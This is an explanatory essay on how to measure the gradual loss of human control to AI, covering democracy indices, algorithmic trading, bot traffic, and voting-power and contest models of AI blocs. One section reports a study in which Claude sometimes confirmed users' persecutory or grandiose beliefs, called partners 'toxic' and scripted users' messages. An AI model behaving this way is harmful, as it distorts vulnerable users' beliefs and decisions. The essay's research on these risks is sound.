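Complex legislation is a warning sign because people who cannot understand a law have trouble judging or changing it. Researchers could count a law's words or its cross-references to other laws, or time how long a trained reader takes to answer questions about it. But most citizens could not understand many tax codes long before AI, so only a change in the trend would be informative. AI could also help citizens understand complicated laws, so that complexity and human control rose together. These measures would also miss control lost through a simple law, such as a one-page law that let an AI system set everyone's benefit payments.

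AI's role in law and security could be measured by the proportion of court rulings it drafts or military targets it proposes. A proportion of rulings, however, gives a parking fine the same weight as a constitutional dispute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that human control in armed forces may decline so subtly that people cede their authority before anyone notices. It suggests methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years. Such studies would need regular access to records that armed forces normally keep secret.

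Whether votes still change outcomes is the proxy for government that comes closest to control itself. Existing measures of democracy are a natural starting point. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a U.S. Democracy Threat Index with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. Forecasters compete for a $10,000 prize pool by estimating the chances of specific events, such as referrals for contempt of court after officials defy a judge. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* welcomes this approach because older democracy indices rely on expert opinion, which is unlikely to convince a sceptic.

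An index of this kind could miss a loss of control to AI entirely, because elections could remain free and fair, and every loser could concede, even as voters lost control. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described voters who keep electing politicians that promise to protect human jobs. In his scenario, competition leaves the winners with no workable way to slow automation, so the voters are disappointed each time.

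A better test might compare what governments do after close elections. If policy is much the same whichever party narrowly wins, the votes may have made little difference, but parties also converge when most voters agree.

Duvenaud also expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems such as ChatGPT. But politicians already depend on human advisers, and he thinks AI advisers may help them represent voters better in the short run. The number of AI-written speeches and bills could therefore rise whether representation is getting better or worse.

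### Krueger's objection to adoption figures

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has objected that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, Krueger argues, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many people would be glad that AI was doing so much valuable work.

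Two software teams that get all their code from AI both have an adoption rate of 100%, even if they differ in how much control they keep. One team might decide what its program should do, test each change and be able to repair the program if the AI service went down. The other might accept every change and no longer know how its program works. Only the first team would pass the take-back test from the previous section. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research problem.

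To address the limits of adoption figures, Krueger mainly suggests combining them with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given industry. An interviewer could ask teams what they would do if their AI service failed tomorrow. Interviews are slow and expensive, though, and people may not know how much they depend on a system until it stops. Krueger also treats rubber-stamping as a sign of disempowerment.

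Testers can look for rubber-stamping by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make human oversight fail. This probably catches many problems, but it is better at finding failures that are easy to stage. It may miss a company whose reviewers spot an error but say nothing because admitting it would create legal liability.

Another remedy is to define power formally. Researchers have proposed scoring a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Someone with savings and free time scores higher than someone with neither, whatever either of them wants. This resembles what Bales calls the power to achieve one's ends.

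Krueger points out a flaw in such definitions. An AI could hand a person a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person's score would be enormous, because it is calculated as if they would press the right buttons for any goal, but they would have gained very little. A usable definition would have to measure what people can achieve with the knowledge they have.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

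Sharma and colleagues, including Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who had both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, studied how people use AI rather than how much they use it. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that summarised groups of conversations so that researchers did not have to read users' messages.

Researchers looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrated with a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, an AI assistant leads the resident to believe the forest is only scrubland. In value judgment distortion, it pressures the resident into ranking economic needs above nature, or the reverse. In action distortion, it drafts a public comment that doesn't match the resident's views.

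It is rarely possible to tell from a conversation whether someone's beliefs or actions changed, so the study mostly rates the exchange's potential to cause a distortion. One Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic reports approximately the following rates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
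|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude typically confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution or a divine mission. In the severe value cases, it declared partners "toxic" or told users whom to leave. In the action cases, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests and told them when to send them. Users usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance.

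Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs that reality distortion had occurred in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, but found none for value judgments. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so.

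The rates support Krueger's objection. Software development was the most common subject, at about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion. For relationships and lifestyle, a much rarer subject, the rate was about 8%. A count of AI use would therefore give the most weight to the subject with the least sign of distortion. But the study was not designed to detect the kind of loss the second software team suffered. It treats purely technical conversations as irrelevant, and it does not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the skill is needed to see the world accurately or act on one's values. It gives the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. Under the take-back test, that navigator has lost some control, because the ship depends on the satellites.

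Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss private matters. These conversations also got a thumbs up more often than average, so user satisfaction would be a misleading indicator of control.

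The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats a "mild" rating and a "moderate" one as agreeing. The results also cover only one company's product, and people may use other assistants differently.

Even perfect ratings would not give a share of control, because they would yield a share of conversations, not of decisions or resources. If 1,000 people each had 120 conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean that about 20 of the 120,000 conversations showed severe potential for action distortion. Those 20 might come from 20 different people or from one person who regularly asks an AI what to do. One might concern a birthday message and another the sale of a house. To calculate a share of control, researchers would need a list of the important decisions in these people's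 lives and evidence of who made each one.

Sharma and colleagues also measure a different kind of power, situational empowerment, which they define as seeing one's circumstances accurately and acting on one's own values within them. By this definition, a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire who has been deceived can be disempowered. If AI systems ran every company and ministry, but people understood this perfectly and wrote their own messages, the rate of distortion could be zero even though the human share of control was close to zero. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment.

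### Indexes and dashboards

The Gradual Disempowerment Index is one of two projects that aim to track gradual disempowerment as a whole. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, his co-author and the chief executive of Metaculus, was trying to create it with others. They want to turn vague claims, such as that humans will be unable to advocate for their own interests, into questions with checkable answers. Duvenaud considers this very hard, partly because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something. As of early December 2026, no values for the index appear to have been published.

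The website *Tracking AI Influence* takes the simpler approach of collecting indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, alongside news about gradual disempowerment. A dashboard like this can show that AI is spreading, but it is open to Krueger's objection that the influence of AI systems may grow because people are using them to get what they want.

Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence. They offer it as shorthand for an existing assessment, not as a way to make one. The number also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

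Duvenaud doubts that a fixed list of indicators will stay relevant. The fraction of people with jobs, for example, might not matter much in a very different economy. He, Alec Radford and others are trying to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They would have such a model predict newspaper headlines from 1940 and check how much probability it gave to the real ones. Once the method worked on the past, they could use a current model to predict headlines from 2035. This would forecast how people might lose influence without anyone having to choose the indicators in advance, but it would not measure how much influence people have now.

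## Why trading volume and bot traffic mislead

Trading volume and bot traffic measure activity, and a program can be very active without deciding much. Programs carry out most of the trading in many financial markets, and bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically, generate about half of web traffic by some counts. These statistics go back years, unlike most of the proposed indicators of human control, but they don't show that machines already run much of the world.

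### How much trading is algorithmic

European Union law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Suppose a pension fund's managers decide to sell $1 billion of shares and use a program to split the sale into thousands of small orders. The whole sale counts as algorithmic, even though the managers decided what to sell and how much.

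High-frequency trading is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. The firms that do it trade with their own money, cancel many orders moments after placing them, and usually end the day with purchases and sales that cancel out. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that it accounted for roughly 55% of share trading in the United States and 40% in Europe. It adds that neither of the main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had defined the term.

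The measured amount of high-frequency trading can depend heavily on how it is defined. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), written for the European Securities and Markets Authority, used two methods to measure it in 100 stocks from nine countries during May 2013. One method counted all trading by firms whose main business is high-frequency trading. The other counted all of a firm's trading in a stock if the firm changed or cancelled its orders in that stock quickly enough.

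| High-frequency share of | By firms' main business | By speed of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from investment banks, which account for 22 of the 43 percentage points of value under the speed method. The main-business method leaves the banks out, while the speed method can include slow orders they place for clients. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat the two results as a lower and an upper bound.

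The choice of row matters as much. Fast traders place many orders that never become trades, so their share of orders is much higher than their share of value. The headline of WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* is accurate, but it uses the highest number in the table, and a reader could easily miss that the same study also gives a figure of 24%.

Automation is also widespread in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, by the CFTC economists Haynes and Roberts (2019), found that between November 2016 and October 2018 automated systems accounted for 55.5% of trading volume in agricultural futures, 73.7% in share futures and 84.4% in currency futures. If trading volume measured control, these figures would mean that machines controlled most of the currency futures market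 years before ChatGPT was released.

### Turnover and holdings

Trading volume counts the same dollar every time it changes hands. In a hypothetical market with two participants, a pension fund managed by people holds $100 billion of shares and trades $20 billion a year. The other participant is a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell and earns a small margin on each trade. Its software runs without staff, holds $0.1 billion of shares and trades $100 billion a year by turning them over 1,000 times.

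| | Holdings | Share of holdings | Trading per year | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | $100 billion | 99.9% | $20 billion | 17% |
| Market maker | $0.1 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion | 83% |

Software accounts for most of the trading volume in this market, but people direct nearly all the wealth in it. If the fund halved its trading, the market maker's share of volume would rise to 91%, although the fund would still own 99.9% of the shares.

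Haynes and Roberts found a similar pattern in real markets. In many futures products, large automated traders typically closed their positions in much less than a day, often within a minute, while manual traders held theirs far longer. A firm that buys and sells a company's shares all day and owns none by the evening has no vote at the annual meeting and little reason to care whether the company builds a new factory.

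Frequent traders may still have more influence than their holdings suggest, because trades set prices. The pension fund's holdings are worth $100 billion only at the latest market price, and a company with a high share price can raise money more easily. But a market maker can push prices only so far, because it would soon lose money if it quoted prices far from what other investors would pay.

Many trading programs also leave the important choices to people. The futures industry's trade association, FIA (2016), told the CFTC that automated systems are based on "decision rules programmed by humans". FIA had an interest in making its members' software sound firmly under human control, but the description probably fitted most programs of the time. If a firm can change what its program trades by rewriting the rules, the program passes the reasons test however much it trades. Systems that learn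 their own strategies might not pass it, and trading volume figures don't distinguish between the two kinds.

### How much web traffic comes from bots

Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) attributes 53% of web traffic in 2025 to bots. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), the web page for the same research, puts the previous year's share at 51%. Bad bots, such as those that try stolen passwords, made up 40% of traffic in 2025, and harmless ones, such as search engines' crawlers, made up 13%. Thales owns Imperva and sells the kind of bot protection the report recommends, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), the 53% figure covers traffic that Thales protects, including login and checkout pages, where bots are unusually common.

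Thales's chart shows the human share of traffic rising from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019, then falling to 47% in 2025, although Thales describes human traffic as declining steadily. Bots already made up nearly half of this traffic in 2015, before AI agents existed.

Cloudflare, an internet company whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, publishes figures on bot traffic on a public dashboard. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans for the first time. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the bots' share at 57.5% of webpage requests. Prince called the data rough, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, points out that the same dashboard attributes about two thirds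 of traffic to humans when it counts every kind of request.

| Source of data | What it counts | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Traffic to sites and applications it protects | 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests | June 2026 | 34.8% |

Cloudflare's two figures can both be right. When a person opens a news article, the browser requests the page and then, say, 49 images, fonts and other files. A crawler that wants only the text may request just the page. If each visits once, the crawler makes half of the page requests but only about 2% of all requests.

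Mixing these measures can create a false trend. FlowingData (2025), a data visualisation site, quoted Cloudflare's estimate that bots made about 30% of all requests. Nine months later, FlowingData (2026) compared that 30% with Prince's announcement and asked whether bots would reach 90% the following year. But TechnologyChecker found that the bot share of all requests rose only from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% a year later.

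Even the claim of a first crossover is doubtful. Belson (2025) reports in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than humans. That leaves humans with about 43% and bots of all kinds with about 57%, almost exactly the share that Prince announced 17 months later. By December 2025 the human share had risen to 47%. Cloudflare may have changed how it identifies bots in the meantime. TechnologyChecker suspects such a change in late September 2026, when the bot share of all requests jumped from about 35% to nearly 40% and rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

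Cloudflare also has a commercial interest. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) repeats that most internet traffic is no longer human while promoting Cloudflare's tools for controlling and charging for AI companies' access to websites.

### What a request is worth

Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as all non-human traffic. This includes uptime checks, in which a program regularly requests a page to make sure a site is working. A program that checks once a minute makes 525,600 requests a year, about 10,000 times as many as a person who visits once a week. Those requests have no important effect unless the site goes down, while the person might read an article there and change their vote.

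The bot share of traffic also varies between countries for reasons that have little to do with how much control people have over their lives. In June 2026, TechnologyChecker found shares of 76.6% in Singapore, 49.4% in the United States and 11.8% in Mexico. The highest shares are in places with many data centres.

AI accounts for only part of this traffic. According to Belson, AI bots made an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025, less than the 4.5% from Google's main crawler, which gathers pages both for search and for training AI. Thales classifies 85% of the AI traffic it can detect as coming from crawlers that collect training data, and 15% as coming from programs responding to a user's prompt. Crawling may affect the answers people later get from chatbots, but the number of pages copied doesn't measure that effect.

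When an AI system does act for someone, the number of requests can exaggerate its role. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the research engineer Sandi Besen estimates that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches. If one person opens a single page and another asks an agent a question that leads it to open 20, bots make 95% of the requests, even though a person started both tasks. Krueger's objection to adoption figures also applies here, because the agent may have given its user more control.

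### Where speed and spending matter

The best reason to take automated trading seriously as a threat to human control is its speed. Bouveret and colleagues found that high-frequency firms changed or cancelled 40% of their orders in less than 0.2 seconds, roughly the time a person needs to react to a flash of light. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) examines the role high-frequency trading may have played. In August 2012, a malfunctioning algorithm cost the trading firm Knight Capital $420 million.

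Knight's owners had legal title to the money, and its staff could change the software, but neither prevented the loss. The take-back test therefore needs a time limit, since being able to recover a resource by tomorrow helps little if a program can lose it in minutes. Trading volume would have given little warning, because automated systems also do most of the trading on calm days. Regulators would learn more from how much a program could lose before a person or an automatic halt stopped it.

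Web traffic could become more informative as agents start to buy things. Osmonbekov, citing the security company HUMAN Security, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. This growth started from very little, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises the same research, describes agents as still a tiny percentage of total traffic.

The money involved was also small. In July 2026 the research firm PitchBook estimated that agents were handling about 1%, or $200 billion, of the $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them. Forsy, a startup, put the economic value attributable to agents at $36 billion a year. The figures measure different things, but neither suggests that agents directed close to half of the online economy. PitchBook's analyst Rudy Yang attributed the low share to unsolved problems with payments and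 legal liability. As companies solve these problems, more visits by agents will end in a purchase, and the number of visits will better indicate who directs spending, though the value of the purchases would still be a better measure.

### A checklist for indicators

The problems with trading volume and bot traffic suggest five questions to ask of any proposed indicator:

1. **Does it count something people want to control?** Holdings, spending and important decisions qualify. Orders and page requests mostly don't, unless researchers weight each one by its consequences.
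2. **Does the definition stay the same?** A trend is meaningful only if every point on it uses the same total and the same method. Where experts disagree about the method, a range such as 24% to 43% is more honest than one number.
3. **Does it separate carrying out instructions from choosing them?** A program that splits up a sale ordered by a pension fund should not count in the same way as one that decides what to sell.
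4. **Does it change when control changes, and only then?** One way to check is to invent two cases, one in which activity changes but control doesn't, and another in which control changes but activity doesn't. Volume fails the first check when the pension fund trades less.
5. **Can someone without a stake in the result reproduce it?** A company that sells bot protection may publish accurate figures, but outsiders need to see what it counted.

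One proxy that Kulveit and colleagues suggest is the amount AI spends without supervision. It would do well on the first two questions if payment companies kept to one definition, and on the fifth if auditors could inspect the records. To answer the third and fourth questions, researchers could apply the reasons test to a sample of agents.

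## Why influence is not proportional to share

Knowing that AI systems held 40% of the voting shares in a company and always voted together wouldn't be enough to tell how much say they had in running it, because that also depends on how the other 60% is divided. The AI systems might win almost every vote if thousands of unconnected people held the rest, but if one person held it all, they could win only when that person agreed with them. Voting power indices, which researchers have developed since the 1940s, are formulas for converting shares of votes into shares of influence.

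### Decisive coalitions and swings

The indices apply to bodies with weighted voting, where members may have different numbers of votes and a proposal passes if its supporters together have enough votes. A coalition is any group of members who vote the same way, whether or not they planned to. A decisive coalition, or winning coalition, has enough votes to pass a proposal on its own. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track the human composition of their decisive coalitions over time.

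A member has a swing when a coalition wins with that member's votes but would lose without them. For example, a company might have three shareholders, Ann with 50 votes, Ben with 49 and Cleo with 1, and require 51 votes to pass a proposal.

| Decisive coalition | Votes | Who has a swing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 99 | Ann, Ben |
| Ann and Cleo | 51 | Ann, Cleo |
| Ann, Ben and Cleo | 100 | Ann |

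Ann has three of the five swings, and Ben and Cleo have one each, so their shares of the swings are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Ben's 49% of the votes therefore gives him no more influence than Cleo's 1%, because neither can pass anything without Ann, and either can give Ann the extra vote she needs.

Small changes in share can cause large changes in influence. If Ann bought one vote from Ben, she would have 51 votes and all the swings. If she instead sold one vote to Cleo, the three would have 49, 49 and 2 votes. Any two of them could then pass a proposal, and Ann's share of the swings would drop from 3/5 to 1/3.

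A member can also have votes but no influence. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the predecessor of the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972. The other five countries had two or four votes each, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Any group of the other countries had an even number of votes, so it could never have exactly 11 and need Luxembourg's vote to reach 12.

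### The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

Ann's score of 3/5 is her Banzhaf index, a measure that the geneticist Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed again in 1965. It has two forms. The absolute form divides a member's swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of possible coalitions of the other members when there are *n* members. This is the probability that the member's vote would change the outcome if everyone else voted by coin toss. It is 3/4 for Ann and 1/4 each for Ben and Cleo. The normalised form divides each member's swings by the total number of swings, so the scores add up to 1.

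Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other main index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, and applied it to bodies such as the United States Congress. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes first give the coalition enough to win is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. Three shareholders can join in six orders. Ann is pivotal whenever she comes second or third, which happens in four of them, while Ben and Cleo are pivotal in one each. Their scores are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

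The sociologist James Coleman objected to counting orders. In a large body, the method gives a very small or very large coalition much more weight than a medium-sized one. Size has no obvious relevance if the aim is to find out who can turn defeat into victory. Coleman also thought that the method treated winning as a prize for the winners to divide, whereas most votes decide whether a group takes some action. A decision to build a dam, for example, affects a resident in much the same way however the resident voted.

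In many voting bodies the choice of index makes little difference, because both indices give results close to members' shares of the votes. Penrose argued that under majority rule, the ratio between two voters' power approaches the ratio between their votes as the number of voters grows. In *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, Lindner and Machover (2003) prove this for some special cases and give a counterexample, of a kind they regard as contrived. If one voter has a single vote and all the others have three each, that voter has no power when the number of others is odd, but as much as anyone else when it is even. Under the Treaty of Nice's voting rules for a European Union of 27 countries, each country's Banzhaf index was within 10% of its share of the votes.

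A share of votes is a fairly good guide to influence when there are many independent voters and none is much larger than the rest, but a poor one when a large group votes together.

### One bloc among many small voters

Let a bloc have a share *w* of the votes and a huge number of small voters have the rest, with a simple majority needed. The bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is easy to derive. When the bloc joins the coalition, the small voters who have already joined may have any total from 0 to 1 − *w*, and every total in that range is equally likely. The bloc is pivotal if this total is below one half but within *w* of it. As long as *w* is no more than one half, those totals cover a range of length *w*, so the probability is

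*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

For example, if the bloc has 20% of the votes, the earlier arrivals have between 0 and 80%. The bloc is pivotal if the earlier arrivals have between 30% and 50%, which is a quarter of that range. The bloc's power reaches 1 when it has half the votes and stays at 1 for any larger share.

| Bloc's share of votes | Bloc's power | Small voters' combined power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
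| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If AI systems with 40% of the votes act as a bloc and the humans are dispersed, humans have 60% of the votes but only a third of the power. If instead humans have 40% of the votes and act as a bloc while the AI systems are dispersed, humans have two thirds of the power. Humans would then have twice as much power with 40% of the votes as with 60%. A measure of the human share of control that left out coordination would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

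It is unclear whether AI systems or people would coordinate better. Copies of one AI model might vote alike without communicating, because they reason in the same way, but AI systems that work for rival companies might vote against each other. People can coordinate through parties, unions and governments, but these often disagree.

Small voters have a reason to form their own blocs. Gelman calculates that, in a simple model, a bloc benefits its members most when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 people in an electorate of a million. Voters with different preferences form blocs only if they are roughly balanced politically, and they may keep forming and leaving blocs as they compete for power. Dispersed humans could therefore respond to an AI bloc by organising, but might find it hard to stay organised.

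The Banzhaf index gives a large bloc even more power. Petróczy calculates both indices for a bloc with 20% of the votes and a growing number of small voters with equal weight.

| Number of small voters | Bloc's Banzhaf index | Bloc's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 25% |
| 100 | 74% | 25% |
| 200 | 98% | 25% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 25% |

The two indices differ because they are based on different assumptions about the small voters. Under the Banzhaf index, each small voter is equally likely to vote for or against, independently of the others. With 100 small voters, the number in favour is between 38 and 62 about 99% of the time, and within that range the bloc's vote settles the result. The normalised index is lower, at 74%, because it also counts the small voters' swings, which are rare for each voter but add up across 100 of them. With more small voters, their split gets closer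 to even and the bloc's power approaches 100%.

Using the Shapley–Shubik index amounts to assuming that support among the small voters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The bloc decides the result only if support is between 37.5% and 62.5%, which happens a quarter of the time. Which index to use therefore depends partly on how closely people's opinions actually move together.

### Higher thresholds and vetoes

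A bloc's power also depends on the size of the majority needed. Under simple majority rule, a bloc with 40% of the votes has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.67. If a proposal needs 85%, the bloc's index falls to 0.25, even though nothing can pass without it. This is because the bloc is pivotal only when the voters who join before it have between 45% and 60% of the votes, out of a possible range of 0 to 60%.

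The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85% of votes for its most important decisions. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) observes that the United States, with about 18% at the time, could block any of these decisions. Leech argues that this veto did not give the United States control of the IMF, because control also requires the power to get one's own proposals adopted. Similarly, humans who kept a fifth of the votes under such a rule could preserve existing arrangements but could not improve them, so they might be unable to reverse a decline.

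Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 IMF members for thresholds from 50% to 87%. Countries' power was closest to their share of the votes at a threshold of 58% or 59%. A falling share of votes also doesn't prove that a country's influence is falling. Petróczy cites research by Dreyer and Schotter (1980) on an amendment to the IMF's rules that reduced 38 countries' shares of the votes but increased their Banzhaf power.

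### Control of companies with a minority of shares

Companies offer a way to check the indices against experience. Investors and regulators have long believed that a shareholder can control a company with well under half its shares if the rest are spread among many owners. Berle and Means called this "working control". They concluded from contests for shareholders' votes, press reports and stockbrokers' opinions that it usually took about 20% of the votes. The London Stock Exchange later set the figure at 30% in its rules.

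Leech calculated both indices for the largest shareholder in each of 444 British companies in the mid-1980s, none of which had a majority owner. Only holdings above 0.25% were known, so he calculated each index twice, once assuming the remaining shares had as few holders as possible and once assuming they had infinitely many. The table gives the range for four of the companies.

| Company | Largest stake | Second-largest stake | Banzhaf index of largest | Shapley–Shubik index of largest |
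|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22% | 3% | 98–100% | 28% |
| Liberty | 23% | 23% | 20–23% | 25% |
| Securicor | 32% | 7% | 93–97% | 45% |
| Bulgin | 31% | 22% | 37–55% | 36% |

The largest shareholders in Sun Life and Liberty held stakes of almost the same size. By the Banzhaf index, Sun Life's largest shareholder had nearly all the power, but Liberty had a second shareholder with an equal stake, so each of the two had less than a quarter. The Shapley–Shubik index hardly distinguished between the two companies. Leech concluded that that index should be rejected as a measure of shareholders' power, and that the evidence gave no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

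But the Banzhaf index fits the 20% rule only loosely. In more than half of the 85 companies whose largest stake was between 20% and 30%, the largest shareholder's index was below 50%. It was above 95% in at most ten of the 85. The fit is much better for stakes above 40%, where the index exceeded 95% in 18 of 19 companies. Leech had no direct record of who controlled each company, so the test compares the indices with general expert opinion. Direct evidence is scarce because large shareholders tend to pressure managers in private instead of outvoting them at meetings.

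Ownership chains can increase a minority owner's control further. An investor with 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, has a claim to only about 13% of the third company's profits but can outvote everyone else in all three. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) traced such chains among 43,060 transnational corporations and their owners and subsidiaries, using 2007 data. The network contained about 600,000 companies and people and a million ownership links.

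Vitali and colleagues used three rules to estimate control from ownership. Under the first, control equals the percentage owned. Under the second, which they used for their main results, an owner with more than half the shares has all the control and the others have none. Under the third, each shareholder's control is proportional to the square of their stake. If one shareholder has 20% and 80 others have 1% each, the largest shareholder has 20% of the control under the first rule, none under the second and 83% under the third.

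"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the combined value of transnational corporations. The top-ranked shareholders had about ten times as much control as expected from their wealth. A core of 147 corporations, three quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40% of the control and owned most of one another's shares. Control was similarly concentrated under all three rules the paper used to infer it from share ownership.

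If those 737 shareholders let AI systems cast their votes, most of the control over these corporations would depend on whether the systems passed the reasons and take-back tests. Nobody would have to sell a share, and the 43,060 corporations could keep their human managers. But the shareholders may not act as a bloc. Vitali and colleagues found no study that showed or ruled out that the core had ever acted together, and some theorists argue that financial firms generally don't buy shares to gain control. The figures therefore describe only how much influence these shareholders could have.

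### Contests without votes

Wars and struggles for a market have no voting rules. Economists often model them with a contest function, in which the chance of winning depends on the resources each side commits. If one side commits *x* and the other *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*x*ᵐ ÷ (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

The higher the number *m*, the more the contest favours the side with more resources. When *m* is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources, as in a raffle where each dollar buys one ticket.

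Suppose one side has 40% of the resources and the other has 60%. If *m* is 2, the smaller side's chance of winning is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. The second row of the table covers the case where the smaller side splits into two rivals with 20% each and only one of the three parties can win.

| | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United 40% against 60% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| Two rivals with 20% each against 60%, combined chance | 40% | 18% | 7% |

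Dividing the smaller side does not change its chance of winning when *m* is 1, but cuts that chance by more than two thirds when *m* is 3. Coordination therefore matters in contests as well as in votes, though for a different reason. A minority bloc gains power in a vote because its opponents are divided. In a contest against a united majority, a united minority is still at a disadvantage, but it does better than a divided minority would.

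The formula is simple enough to apply to almost anything, but its result depends heavily on *m*, which nobody has measured for a conflict between humans and AI systems. It also ignores advantages that don't come from the amount of resources, such as surprise or a strong defensive position. A 23% chance of winning is also different from keeping 23% of what is at stake. If the winner takes everything, the loser's share of control drops to zero at once, even if both sides' shares had changed only gradually before.

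### Objections to the indices

The indices are calculated as if votes followed a simple random pattern, which real votes do not. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-tossing assumption behind the Banzhaf index. If voters decided independently, an electorate four times as large would on average have a winning margin half as big in percentage terms. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the trend across states implied a margin only about a fifth smaller. Elections to US legislatures and in European countries did not fit the coin-tossing pattern either.

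Gelman and colleagues attribute this to local, regional and national swings in opinion, since a recession or a scandal can move many voters in the same direction. To check, they removed the national swings from the presidential results and shuffled the congressional districts at random among the states. In these artificial elections, margins shrank almost exactly as the coin-tossing model predicts.

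Their study concerns the power of individual voters, but it also weakens the Banzhaf result for a single bloc. A bloc with 20% of the votes decides the result only when support among everyone else is between 37.5% and 62.5%. If that support averaged 65% and was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the bloc would decide the result of about 40% of votes, far fewer than the nearly 100% the Banzhaf index implies for a large electorate. An AI bloc would have the least influence on matters where most people agree, as long as people could still vote on them.

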